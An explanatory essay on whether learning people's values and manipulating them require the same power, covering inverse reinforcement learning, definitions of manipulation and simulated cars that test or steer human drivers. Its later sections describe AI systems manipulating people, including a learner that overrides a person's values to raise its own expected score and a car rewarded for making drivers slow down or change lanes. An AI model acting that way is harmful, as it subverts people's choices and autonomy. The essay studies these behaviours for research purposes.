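# Learning people's values and influencing people: whether an AI needs the same power for both

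## What it means to learn someone's values and to influence them

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from what they do and say, so that a machine can act on it. Watching people is the easiest method, but most behaviour is consistent with many different sets of wants. A learner that can change people's circumstances finds out more, but anyone with that power can also use it to coerce them.

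### A menu with two drinks

A host offers a guest tea or water every afternoon, and she always takes tea. He can fairly conclude that she prefers tea to water, but he has learned nothing about where she ranks coffee. Her choices are consistent with ranking coffee above tea, between tea and water, or below both. Offering her the same two drinks for another thousand afternoons would not rule out any of these rankings.

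So he adds coffee to the menu. If she switches to it, only the first ranking fits her choices. If she stays with tea, two rankings still fit, and he can find out which is right by offering her only coffee and water another afternoon. But suppose the host praises the coffee as he brings it out, and she takes it. She may have wanted coffee all along, or the praise may have persuaded her, so her choice no longer shows what she wanted before he spoke.

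A person's values, or preferences, are what that person wants or judges better, as distinct from what they choose in one situation. (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) separate the two terms in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they hold that people construct their preferences out of their reasons and values.) A reward function models someone's values by assigning a numerical score to each state or outcome. Scores of 0 for water, 1 for tea and 2 for coffee describe a guest who takes coffee whenever she can get it, and so do scores of 10, 20 and 30. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. They show that adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, always produces a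 behaviourally equivalent function.

Values are identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of it would single them out, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. Some kinds of data can distinguish values that others cannot. Suppose one guest values water, tea and coffee at 0, 0.1 and 2, and another values them at 0, 1.9 and 2. Both rank the drinks in the same order, so their choices from a menu of drinks cannot tell them apart, but their choices about a gamble can. A coin toss between coffee and water is worth 1 on average to both guests, so the first prefers the toss to a certain cup of tea and the second prefers the tea.

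Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, has had this problem from the start. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the field's usual models of behaviour, and typically some does. Part of it is harmless, as with the dollars and cents. The rest comes from watching the person in too few situations, and Amin and Singh proved that a learner can remove it if it can choose the environments in which it watches them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch likewise show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

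In active learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask or which situations to observe. The host does this by picking tomorrow's menu based on the questions today's menu left open. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a use with higher stakes. Researchers show people two patients who need the same kidney and ask who should get it, and an algorithm can choose each new pair to make the answer as informative as possible.

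All of this assumes that people pick what they want. A common model of imperfect choosers makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the average score that c would bring and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. Flipping the signs of both β and every score leaves their product unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices on every possible menu. A guest who loves tea and chooses well therefore looks exactly like a guest who hates tea and reliably chooses what she hates. We can rule out the second guest only by assuming that people don't choose that way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their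 degree of rationality. A host can learn the guest's values from new menus only by first assuming something about how she chooses, and such an assumption is much safer for drinks than for cigarettes.

### What a good experiment leaves alone

The praise was a problem because two things changed at once. A good experiment on someone's values changes the options but not the values or how the person expresses them.

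*(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) provides a notation in which a choice depends on a menu A and a frame f. A frame is any observable feature that should not matter to a rational assessment but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of a list, the default option or the amount of advertising. In one of the paper's examples, a person picks the item with the highest product of its weight and its number of advertisements. Suppose a guest gives tea a weight of 3, coffee 2 and water 1. With one advertisement each, she picks tea. If her host advertises coffee a second time, coffee scores 4 to tea's 3, and she picks coffee. Her weights are unchanged, but an observer who records only menus and choices will conclude that she prefers coffee.

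Keswani and colleagues note that active learning commonly assumes people's preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the questions. They then simulated people whose moral preferences shifted partway through. When the cases had few features, one of the two active methods they tried recovered well. When the cases had many features and the shifts were drastic, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse, because each new question was based on answers that no longer held.

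Changing only the menu is also harder than it sounds. Economists' consistency conditions on choice have a known class of counterexamples. One reply, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, is that the conditions were meant only for menu changes that tell the chooser nothing new about the options. Suppose a café that serves tea and water installs an expensive espresso machine and adds coffee to its menu. A customer who used to order water may take the machine as a sign that somebody there cares about hot drinks, and order tea instead.

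### Four kinds of influence

People's choices depend on the options they have, what they believe about those options, what they want, and how they turn what they want into a choice. Someone else can influence each of these.

Influence over options is the power to change what a person can choose or what their actions lead to, as when a town builds a cycle lane. Influence over information is the power to change what a person sees or believes about the options, as when a friend mentions that the milk has gone off. Influence over answers is the power to change how people report or express their values without changing the values themselves. A waiter who hovers over the table and asks whether everything was wonderful will hear that it was, even from diners who disliked the meal. Influence over values is the power to change what a person cares about, as when an aunt takes her bored nephew to the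 opera every winter until he loves it. Such influence can be harmless. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) regards preference change as natural and limits its concern to shifts that are large or rapid and are driven more by a system than by the person.

The host's praise might belong to any of the last three, and the host can't tell which from one cup of coffee. The praise may have informed the guest that the beans were fresh. The guest may still have preferred tea and taken the coffee to be polite. Or she may have acquired the taste over some weeks.

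Offering options is not always enough to learn someone's values, either. If the guest refuses coffee because she thinks it will keep her awake, the host can truthfully tell her that this coffee is decaffeinated and offer it again. Her response shows him whether she dislikes coffee or dislikes lying awake. He has changed one of her beliefs to learn what she values, without changing what she values.

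### Where manipulation begins

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of all three. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the other person still accepts them after examining them. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's ability to reason. Coercion forcibly limits what the person can decide. The host uses rational persuasion if he says, correctly, that the coffee is fresh, and coercion if he locks up the tea and turns off the water. If he sighs that all his other guests liked the coffee, most people would call that fairly mild manipulation.

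The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the definition of manipulation is disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful overview of the dispute, sorting existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. A recommender system trained to collect clicks over many weeks has such a path, because the posts it shows can change the reader and therefore what they click on later. An incentive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act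 on its incentive, and an untrained system could, with a tiny probability, manipulate someone by accident. Incentives are still worth considering when assessing manipulation, mainly because designers can do something about them.

Intent is harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and they take no position on machine minds. There is no agreed way to measure this. Without this requirement, though, a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying actions at random, counts as a manipulator. Philosophers had already begun to loosen the requirement for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports Marcia Baron's view that wanting to get one's way, together with recklessness about the means, is enough. It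 also considers an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whichever holds users longest. We would call some of those variations manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that unintended manipulation of this sort may be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence and assent to it are being persuaded, and that people who know about it and do not assent are being coerced. The counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss but which most of us still call manipulation. Judged by ordinary usage, the encyclopedia's position seems stronger, since a teenager who nags for a phone is hiding nothing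 and coercing no one. Even those who keep the covertness condition must say what the person has to be unaware of, whether the system's existence, its training or how it makes decisions.

People disagree about whether influence must cause harm to count as manipulation, and about how to measure that harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, which people can see as a benefit, a slight to autonomy, or both. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always involves a harmful process, because it subverts someone's reasoning, but doesn't always lead to a harmful outcome. This distinction has some empirical support. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The European Union's AI Act is based on outcomes, and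 bans subliminal techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But an outcome can only be judged harmful by comparison with an alternative, such as what a reader's politics would have become without a recommender system, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose the alternative neutrally. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more.

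Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that works covertly or bypasses a person's own judgement, though definitions differ on whether it also requires intent and harm.

### One power or two

Does learning a person's values require influence over that person, and if so, what kind? Does manipulation require the same kind? Could a designer give a system enough influence to learn a person's values but too little to manipulate them?

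One answer is that a single power has two uses. A host who can add coffee to the menu to learn what a guest prefers can also remove the tea to change what the guest drinks. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics such as gerrymandering, which he called "structuring the world so you can win" and which leave voters' minds alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Joel Rudinow's case of a man who wants a hospital bed and feigns suicidal intent in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist on duty realises he is pretending, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. He has manoeuvred her without changing her beliefs about him. Learning can also help with this kind of influence, because a host who knows how the guest responds to every menu can choose the one that gets the response he wants. Framing, which nudgers use to influence choices, can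 also be used for learning. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2018) studies when an observer can recover people's preferences and mistakes from their choices under different frames, and shows that this is possible for some models of behaviour.

The other answer is that learning and influencing require two different powers, which partly overlap. Joseph Raz wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options"; it perverts the way the person decides. If he is right, the learner typically works by changing a person's options, which manipulators leave alone. The host can praise the coffee without controlling the menu, and he can change the menu without saying anything. Amin and Singh's learner changes what actions lead to and doesn't need to deceive anyone. An experiment to learn a person's values also fails if those values change, which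 is the very result that an attempt to influence them aims for. On this view, the psychiatrist's case belongs to the overlap. Claudia Mills would not call it manipulation, because she reserves the word for tampering with a person's internal decision-making.

Influencing someone's mind is hard to separate from changing their circumstances. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way changes his friend's options, but the threat feels like as direct an attack on her mind as a lie. Iago changes what Othello believes by changing his surroundings, when he drops a handkerchief where Othello will come across it.

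The two answers lead to different predictions about design. If learning people's values and influencing people require the same power, every restriction that makes a system worse at manipulating people also makes it worse at learning what they want. If they require different powers, some restrictions make it worse at manipulation without affecting its ability to learn.

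## Learning rewards by rebuilding the environment

A psychologist who wants to know what a mouse likes can watch it run through a maze, then move the walls and watch it again. Amin and Singh worked out how much a learner gains from choosing the environments in which it watches an agent.

An environment here consists of states (the squares of the maze), actions, and the probabilities that each action takes the agent from one state to another. It also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it waits. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Amin and Singh assume that this policy earns the agent the highest possible total discounted reward.

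### Why one maze leaves so many answers

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a condition that tells us which reward functions fit an observed policy. Write R for the list of scores, one for each state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a for the table when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

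(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

(I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the discounted reward the agent collects from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying by P_π − P_a compares where the policy takes the agent next with where action a would take it. The condition therefore holds when no single departure from the policy would leave the agent better off.

Each line of this condition is a linear inequality in the scores. In a maze of 100 squares where the agent can move four ways or stay put, there are 400 inequalities, because each square has four actions that the agent did not take. Each inequality rules out the reward functions on one side of a flat boundary. The reward functions that satisfy all 400 usually form a solid with flat faces, and they all explain the behaviour equally well. They always include the one that gives every state zero, because every action is then equally good.

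Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. The psychologist can find out by moving the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward that comes seven steps later counts for 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much. So if the mouse now settles at y, y must be worth at least about a fifth as much to it as x.

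Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. The candidate reward functions predict different behaviour in some environment, but the learner hasn't tried that environment yet. Representational unidentifiability is harmless, because the reward functions differ only by an added constant or a change of unit, which no environment could expose. Amin and Singh remove it by rescaling every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). No series of experiments can rule out total indifference, since an indifferent mouse may do anything, including exactly what a cheese-loving mouse would do. Amin and Singh therefore ask a learner to succeed only with agents that care about something.

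### Fourteen experiments

A learner with total control can make any action lead to any state with any probability. Suppose there are 16 states and the learner must estimate each score to within 1/64.

It begins by looking for the best state. It sorts the states into eight pairs and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays, it likes its present state at least as much as the partner. All eight pairs fit into one environment, so one experiment cuts the candidates from 16 to 8, and three more leave a single winner. Another four experiments find the worst state in the same way. (Four is generous. The worst state must be among the losers of the first round, so the two contests could share their environments.)

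The other 14 states have scores between 0 and 1. In each of them, the learner offers the agent a choice between staying permanently and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst, and the agent cannot leave either one afterwards. On the rescaled scores the gamble is worth p, so the agent takes it when p is above the score of its present state. This works like the earlier coin toss between coffee and water, except that the learner can adjust the probability.

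If a state's true score is 0.70, the agent refuses an even gamble, which tells the learner that the score is at least 0.5. The agent then accepts p = 0.75, refuses 0.625 and 0.6875, and accepts 0.71875 and 0.703125. After these six gambles, the learner knows that the score lies between 0.6875 and 0.703125, an interval 1/64 wide. The learner can search for all 14 scores at once by using a different p in each state, so the total is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 experiments.

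For d states and precision ε, the number of experiments grows as O(log(d/ε)). Doubling the number of states adds two experiments, and doubling the precision adds one. A million states would need about 46 experiments.

All of this is influence over options, but it is enormous. Applied to a person, it would mean deciding what each of their choices leads to, and presenting them with gambles that might leave them stuck in the worst situation they know. Someone with that much power could coerce people without manipulating them. Amin and Singh themselves consider such control unrealistic.

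*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a later paper, requires less control over the environment. It splits the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and a part that belongs to the task, such as getting the car parked. The learner changes only the task reward and leaves the environment alone. In every state the person can stay or leave for a reference state that scores zero, and the learner raises or lowers a bonus for staying until it finds the point where the person switches. A hospital can similarly find out how much a nurse dislikes night shifts by raising the pay for them until she accepts. If the learner can choose the tasks, O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough. The learner still influences the person's options, but employers and shops have this kind of influence every day.

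### An experimenter who can only build walls

Experimenters can't build every environment. A psychologist can't, for example, make a maze in which a mouse steps out of one corner and into the opposite one. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments, such as the mazes it can make by adding walls to a grid. This learner may never identify the reward function completely, so it tries to rule out as many possibilities as it can in a small number of experiments.

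The reward functions that still fit the evidence form a solid, and the greedy rule measures progress by how much of its volume an experiment removes. For each possible maze, the learner calculates how much the least informative behaviour it might see there would remove. It then builds the maze where this worst-case amount is largest. The rule works well because experiments have diminishing returns. A given result never removes more from a small solid than from a larger one that contains it. If the best possible method can guarantee to remove a volume V in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of V in n·ln(V/ε) experiments. For example, it needs about 46 experiments to get within 1% of what the best method achieves in 10.

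Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured error as the largest mistake on any square. The best result from any single maze was off by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's average error was 0.27, while the better of two learners that built mazes at random had an error of 0.97. That is barely better than the error of 1 a learner would have if it identified the square worth 10 but missed all five worth 1. The greedy learner reached the same level after 16 mazes and kept improving, although it chose from only ten candidate mazes each round.

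In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner instead looks for the environment in which acting on its current beliefs would lose the most reward, compared with knowing the true reward. One maze had three goals, and an expert who wanted to reach any of them quickly went to the nearest every time. In three rounds of two demonstrations each, the learner moved obstacles to locate all three goals and most of the lava squares that the expert was avoiding. Learners that used one fixed maze or random mazes missed some of the goals, and some of the random mazes had no route to a goal.

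Their other tests suggest that choosing the environments is not always what matters. They had learners infer rewards for a continuous maze and three simulated robots, then trained new policies on those rewards and measured how well they did in environments that were not in the demonstrations. A score of 0 means the policy did as well as acting at random, and 100 means it did as well as the expert.

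| Task | One environment | Several, at random | Several, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random variation did as well as chosen variation, within the margin of error, and both did much better than a single environment. Choosing helped in the maze and probably with Swimmer. (With Swimmer, though, simply copying the expert beat all three.)

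### Mistakes, moods and unnoticed gaps

Amin and Singh's agent never makes a mistake, and a single one could make the learner's estimate wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the state worth 0.70, the agent mistakenly accepts the even gamble. The learner then searches only below 0.5. The agent correctly refuses every later gamble, so the learner settles on a score just under 0.5. The mistake doesn't show in the record because the learner never offers the same gamble twice. Repeating gambles could catch random mistakes, but it would take more experiments and would not catch a consistent bias, such as refusing any gamble that might end badly.

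The method also assumes that the agent has the same reward function in every environment. If a mouse is hungry in the first maze and full in the third, the learner will wrongly treat its behavior in both as evidence of a single reward function. In people, such changes may last, and the experiments themselves may cause them.

An optimal agent must also know how its new environment works. A mouse that hasn't noticed a gap in the wall will take the long way round, and a learner that assumes the mouse has noticed the gap may conclude that it dislikes the short cut. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem in isolation. In their setup, observers can see an AI system's reward but not its world model, which is its picture of what causes what.

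One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects on the patients it has seen. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match every observation of the AI so far but imply opposite treatments for these patients. They then calculate the weakest preference for each treatment over the other that is consistent with the evidence, on a scale from −1 to 1. A minimum above 0 for one treatment would rule out the other, but the minimums are −0.4 and −0.8, so the AI might choose either. Observing the AI in more environments can tighten these bounds. But if the AI learns only that something about its environment has changed, and not what, observers can't use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

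An observer usually doesn't know a person's rewards or world model for certain. The inference depends on the environment the person believes they are in, so a painted wall works as well as a real one if it fools the mouse and the learner knows it does. A learner that rebuilds someone's surroundings therefore also needs some influence over information, if only to tell the person honestly what it has changed.

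### What no experiment can settle

A learner might drop the assumption that people choose well and try to infer their mistakes along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it can't work out the reward function, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

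A guest who chooses tea may hate it and reliably choose what she hates. Her behaviour would be the same if she wanted nothing and acted out of habit, or if she were perfectly rational and wanted, at each moment, to do exactly what she does.

Scientists usually dismiss explanations like these by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that this measure favours the wrong candidates. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations are hardly any longer, since they consist of that description and a line or two of code. A sensible explanation must also record which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's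 social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behaviour has to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are therefore longer, but they present this as a conjecture. Their result on reversed values is firmer. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity is no help in distinguishing a person's values from their exact opposite.

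They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks Bob is unlikely to have both tens. Or perhaps she loves Bob, wants him to win, and has decided from his confident play that he has them. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. We could tell them apart if we could see how she reached her decision, but that is a different kind of evidence from her behavior.

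The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. It cannot get these from observation. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them. One very strong normative assumption is that people always choose optimally, and a weaker one is that they choose better options more often. The theorem therefore does not contradict Amin and Singh's result, but no amount of power over the environment can replace a normative assumption.

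In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner either leave a person alone or override them, by anything from a manipulative advertisement to brain surgery, so that the person acts as if they had a new reward function. The person's behaviour after an override fits two explanations: they really do want these new things in the new situation, or they want what they always wanted and the learner has pushed them off course.

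Even a small chance that the person truly wants something else can make overriding look worthwhile. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10 to them. The learner could override their values towards something very easy to satisfy, which is worth 100 if they truly want it and 8 if they don't. If the learner assigns a 5% chance to their wanting it, the override has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, so the learner goes ahead. This is steering, because the learner improves its score by changing the person without finding out anything about them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect overriding as an action that leads people to behave in ways that are very bad by their original values. They admit that the test is crude, since failing to make someone perfectly rational would also count.

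### Variation that nobody arranged

A learner can sometimes get varied environments without changing anything. Cao and colleagues study an agent that is slightly random in a known way, taking every action sometimes and better actions more often. Its behaviour in a single environment leaves one number undetermined for each state, because we can assign the states any long-run values and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. With 16 states and two actions, there are 32 rewards to find, one for each action in each state, but the observed action frequencies supply only 16 independent numbers.

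A second agent with the same rewards can supply the rest. Every choice reflects both an action's immediate reward and where the action leads, and a less patient agent gives less weight to where it leads. Comparing two agents with different discount factors can therefore separate these parts, as can comparing behavior in two sufficiently different environments. Two environments can be enough here, while Amin and Singh needed 14, because the frequencies of an agent's choices carry more information than fixed choices. If a guest takes tea nine times out of ten, the frequency shows how strongly she prefers it, whereas always taking tea would show only that she prefers it. Measuring that strength requires knowing exactly how random the agent is, which is again a normative assumption.

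*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". The test builds a matrix from the two experts' transition probabilities and discount factors and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The learner has two unknown long-run values for each state, and one added constant always remains undetermined. It can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant, exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. A modest difference between the environments can be enough. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough for moves to go to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

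They also found a case in which no number of experts is enough. If some part of the world takes its own course whatever anyone does, like the weather, behaviour cannot fully reveal the reward. A farmer works differently in rain and in sunshine, but she never gets to choose between them, so her work won't show which she would rather have. An experimenter who could let her choose the weather would find out, which is one thing that influence over options can do and watching can't. (Watching where she goes on holiday might do nearly as well.)

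Often the learner doesn't need to know the person's exact reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a windy grid, and the rewards stayed ambiguous however many agents they observed. But after they had observed four agents, each in a different wind pattern, any reward function that fitted the data also gave the right behaviour under new wind patterns. Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a learner that can't choose its tasks. It may never identify the person's reward, for instance if it always gets the same task. But if the person demonstrates the right behaviour after every serious mistake, the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) such mistakes, where d is now the number of unknown components in the reward.

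Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through a changing environment, which is more practical than finding two people with identical values. When the price of petrol rises, for example, an observer can learn from who switches to the bus, without having caused the rise or having influence over anyone. But petrol prices seldom rise while everything else stays the same. The rise may come with a war or a recession, which can also change what people believe, and perhaps what they want. An experimenter who controls the change can try to hold everything else constant.

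### Menus that reveal only what was asked

A learner that offers menus has far less power than one that rebuilds mazes, but it may still learn more than it needs. In *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, Kumar (2026) asks when a planner can learn one particular fact about people's preferences from their choices alone. In each experiment, people pick their favourite option from each menu in a set.

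Some facts can be isolated in this way. A menu of tea, coffee and water reveals the guest's favourite without revealing how she ranks the other two. But a host cannot learn only whether water is her least favourite. If she ranks coffee first, he has to offer tea and water alone to find out which she ranks last. If she ranks coffee last, that same menu reveals whether she prefers tea or water. Water isn't her least favourite in that case, so he learns something he didn't ask for.

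Kumar gives a complete test for whether menus can isolate a given fact. Each fact that passes has one smallest set of menus that isolates it, and every other set that isolates it contains those menus. He applies the test to shortlists, where a company wants to know which products a customer would rather have than nothing. Under some natural conditions (for example, the rule for choosing the shortlist treats all products alike and never skips a product that the customer prefers to one on the list), only two kinds of shortlist are possible. The company can learn the customer's single favourite from one menu containing everything, or it can learn all the acceptable products by offering each one against nothing. It cannot, for example, learn just the best two of five products.

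This matters for manipulation because extra knowledge about what someone wants is useful to anyone who later tries to sway them. A company that keeps to the smallest set of menus still controls what is on them, but it collects less of this knowledge. If it insists on the best two, it has to learn more about its customers than which two those are.

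## A self-driving car that tests other drivers

A driver who needs to change lanes on a busy motorway will often edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room. This is an experiment too, and it requires far less power than rebuilding a maze. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car programmed to plan such tests itself. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), by the same researchers, describes one programmed to make other drivers slow down, change lanes or go first.

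### What a nudge can reveal

Both cars predict other drivers with a reward function. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight the drivers gave to keeping up their speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. To predict a reaction, each car assumes that the other driver can foresee its movements over the next few moments and will respond in whatever way scores best on that reward function.

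The testing car has two versions of this model, one for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers. The researchers made the distracted version by hand, by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. The car's belief is the probability it assigns to each version, and it updates this belief after every reaction:

b_{t+1}(φ) ∝ b_t(φ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

Here φ is the type of driver, b_t(φ) is the probability of that type before the reaction, x is the positions and speeds of the two cars, u_R is what the car did and u_H is what the driver did. The last factor is the probability that a driver of that type would react that way. The car calculates it from that type's reward function, using the same exponential model of imperfect choice as in the tea example.

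Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that a driver is attentive and 50% that she is distracted, then edges towards her lane. Attentive drivers brake 80% of the time and distracted drivers 10%. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. Had the car stayed in its lane, perhaps 10% of attentive drivers and 5% of distracted ones would have slowed down anyway. Most drivers would have done nothing, which would have lowered the probability only from 50% to 49%.

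The car measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ). With two types and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when the car is certain. In the example, entropy falls to 0.50 bits if the other driver brakes and 0.68 if not. The driver brakes 45% of the time, so the expected entropy after the nudge is 0.60 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 0.40 bits, compared with 0.01 for staying in lane.

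The car adds this gain to its ordinary driving reward, which covers things like avoiding collisions:

r = r_drive + λ[H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})]

The number λ sets how much driving reward the car will give up for one bit of information. If a nudge lowers the driving reward by 2 points, it is worth making when λ is above about 5. Suppose λ is 10 and the other driver brakes in response to two nudges in a row. The car is now 98% sure she is attentive, and 0.11 bits of uncertainty remain. Even a perfect third test would add only 1.1 points, less than the 2 it would take away, so the car stops testing her.

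*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses this information-gain method as a baseline. It objects that the method may send a robot into situations the robot is uncertain about, even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

### One term turns testing into steering

The steering car has the same kind of driver model and can make the same manoeuvres. Its objective is

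r = r_drive + r_affect

The term r_affect is minus the square of the driver's speed if the car is meant to slow her down, and her sideways position on the road if it is meant to make her change lanes. A programmer can therefore turn the testing car into the steering car by replacing the information term with r_affect.

But the two objectives often favour different manoeuvres, because a good test makes attentive and distracted drivers react differently, while a good way to slow drivers down works on both. Suppose 95% of each type would brake if the car sounded its horn as it edged over. The car's belief that the driver is attentive would stay at 50%, so the horn would be useless as a test, but it would slow down more drivers than the silent nudge.

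Deleting r_affect would not stop the car from steering people. In the steering experiments, the car also merged in front of drivers when that got it to its own goal faster. A planner that can predict how people will react to it and benefits from some of those reactions already has the kind of incentive that Carroll and colleagues look for in their diagrams.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that expands on both papers, describes a test that helps the person tested. To find out whether a driver alongside intends to merge into its lane, the car slows down and shifts away from her to make room. If she wants to merge, she starts to move over. In simulation, she merged sooner than she did beside a car that only observed her, although the car's objective did not reward helping her.

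### Eighteen people in a simulator

In the steering study, ten people drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the self-driving car tried to slow them down by merging in front of them. When it blocked two lanes, they moved towards the third. More of them went first at a crossing when it backed up a little. All these effects were statistically significant, but people's reactions were less exact than the model's, partly because the car used one set of weights for everyone.

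The testing study had eight participants, aged 21 to 26. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and met both a car that tested them and one that only watched. The testing car nudged towards their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a crossing. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66% when they were attentive and 34% when they were distracted. The testing car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the watching car's in both conditions.

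This is good evidence that a nudge can reveal whether someone is looking at a phone. But the car only had to distinguish two types of driver, and the researchers had told each participant which type to be. Real traffic also includes drivers who are attentive but stubborn. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines the two lines of work and reports that testing drivers also made the car more efficient.

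### Attention is narrower than values

These cars mostly infer driving style or attention, which is much narrower than a person's values. A driver on her phone wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone, but she hasn't seen the other car. The model of a distracted driver predicts her behaviour by giving her a weaker aversion to collisions. This is adequate for predicting whether she will brake, but it is wrong about her values. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since failing to notice something and not caring about it can produce the same driving.

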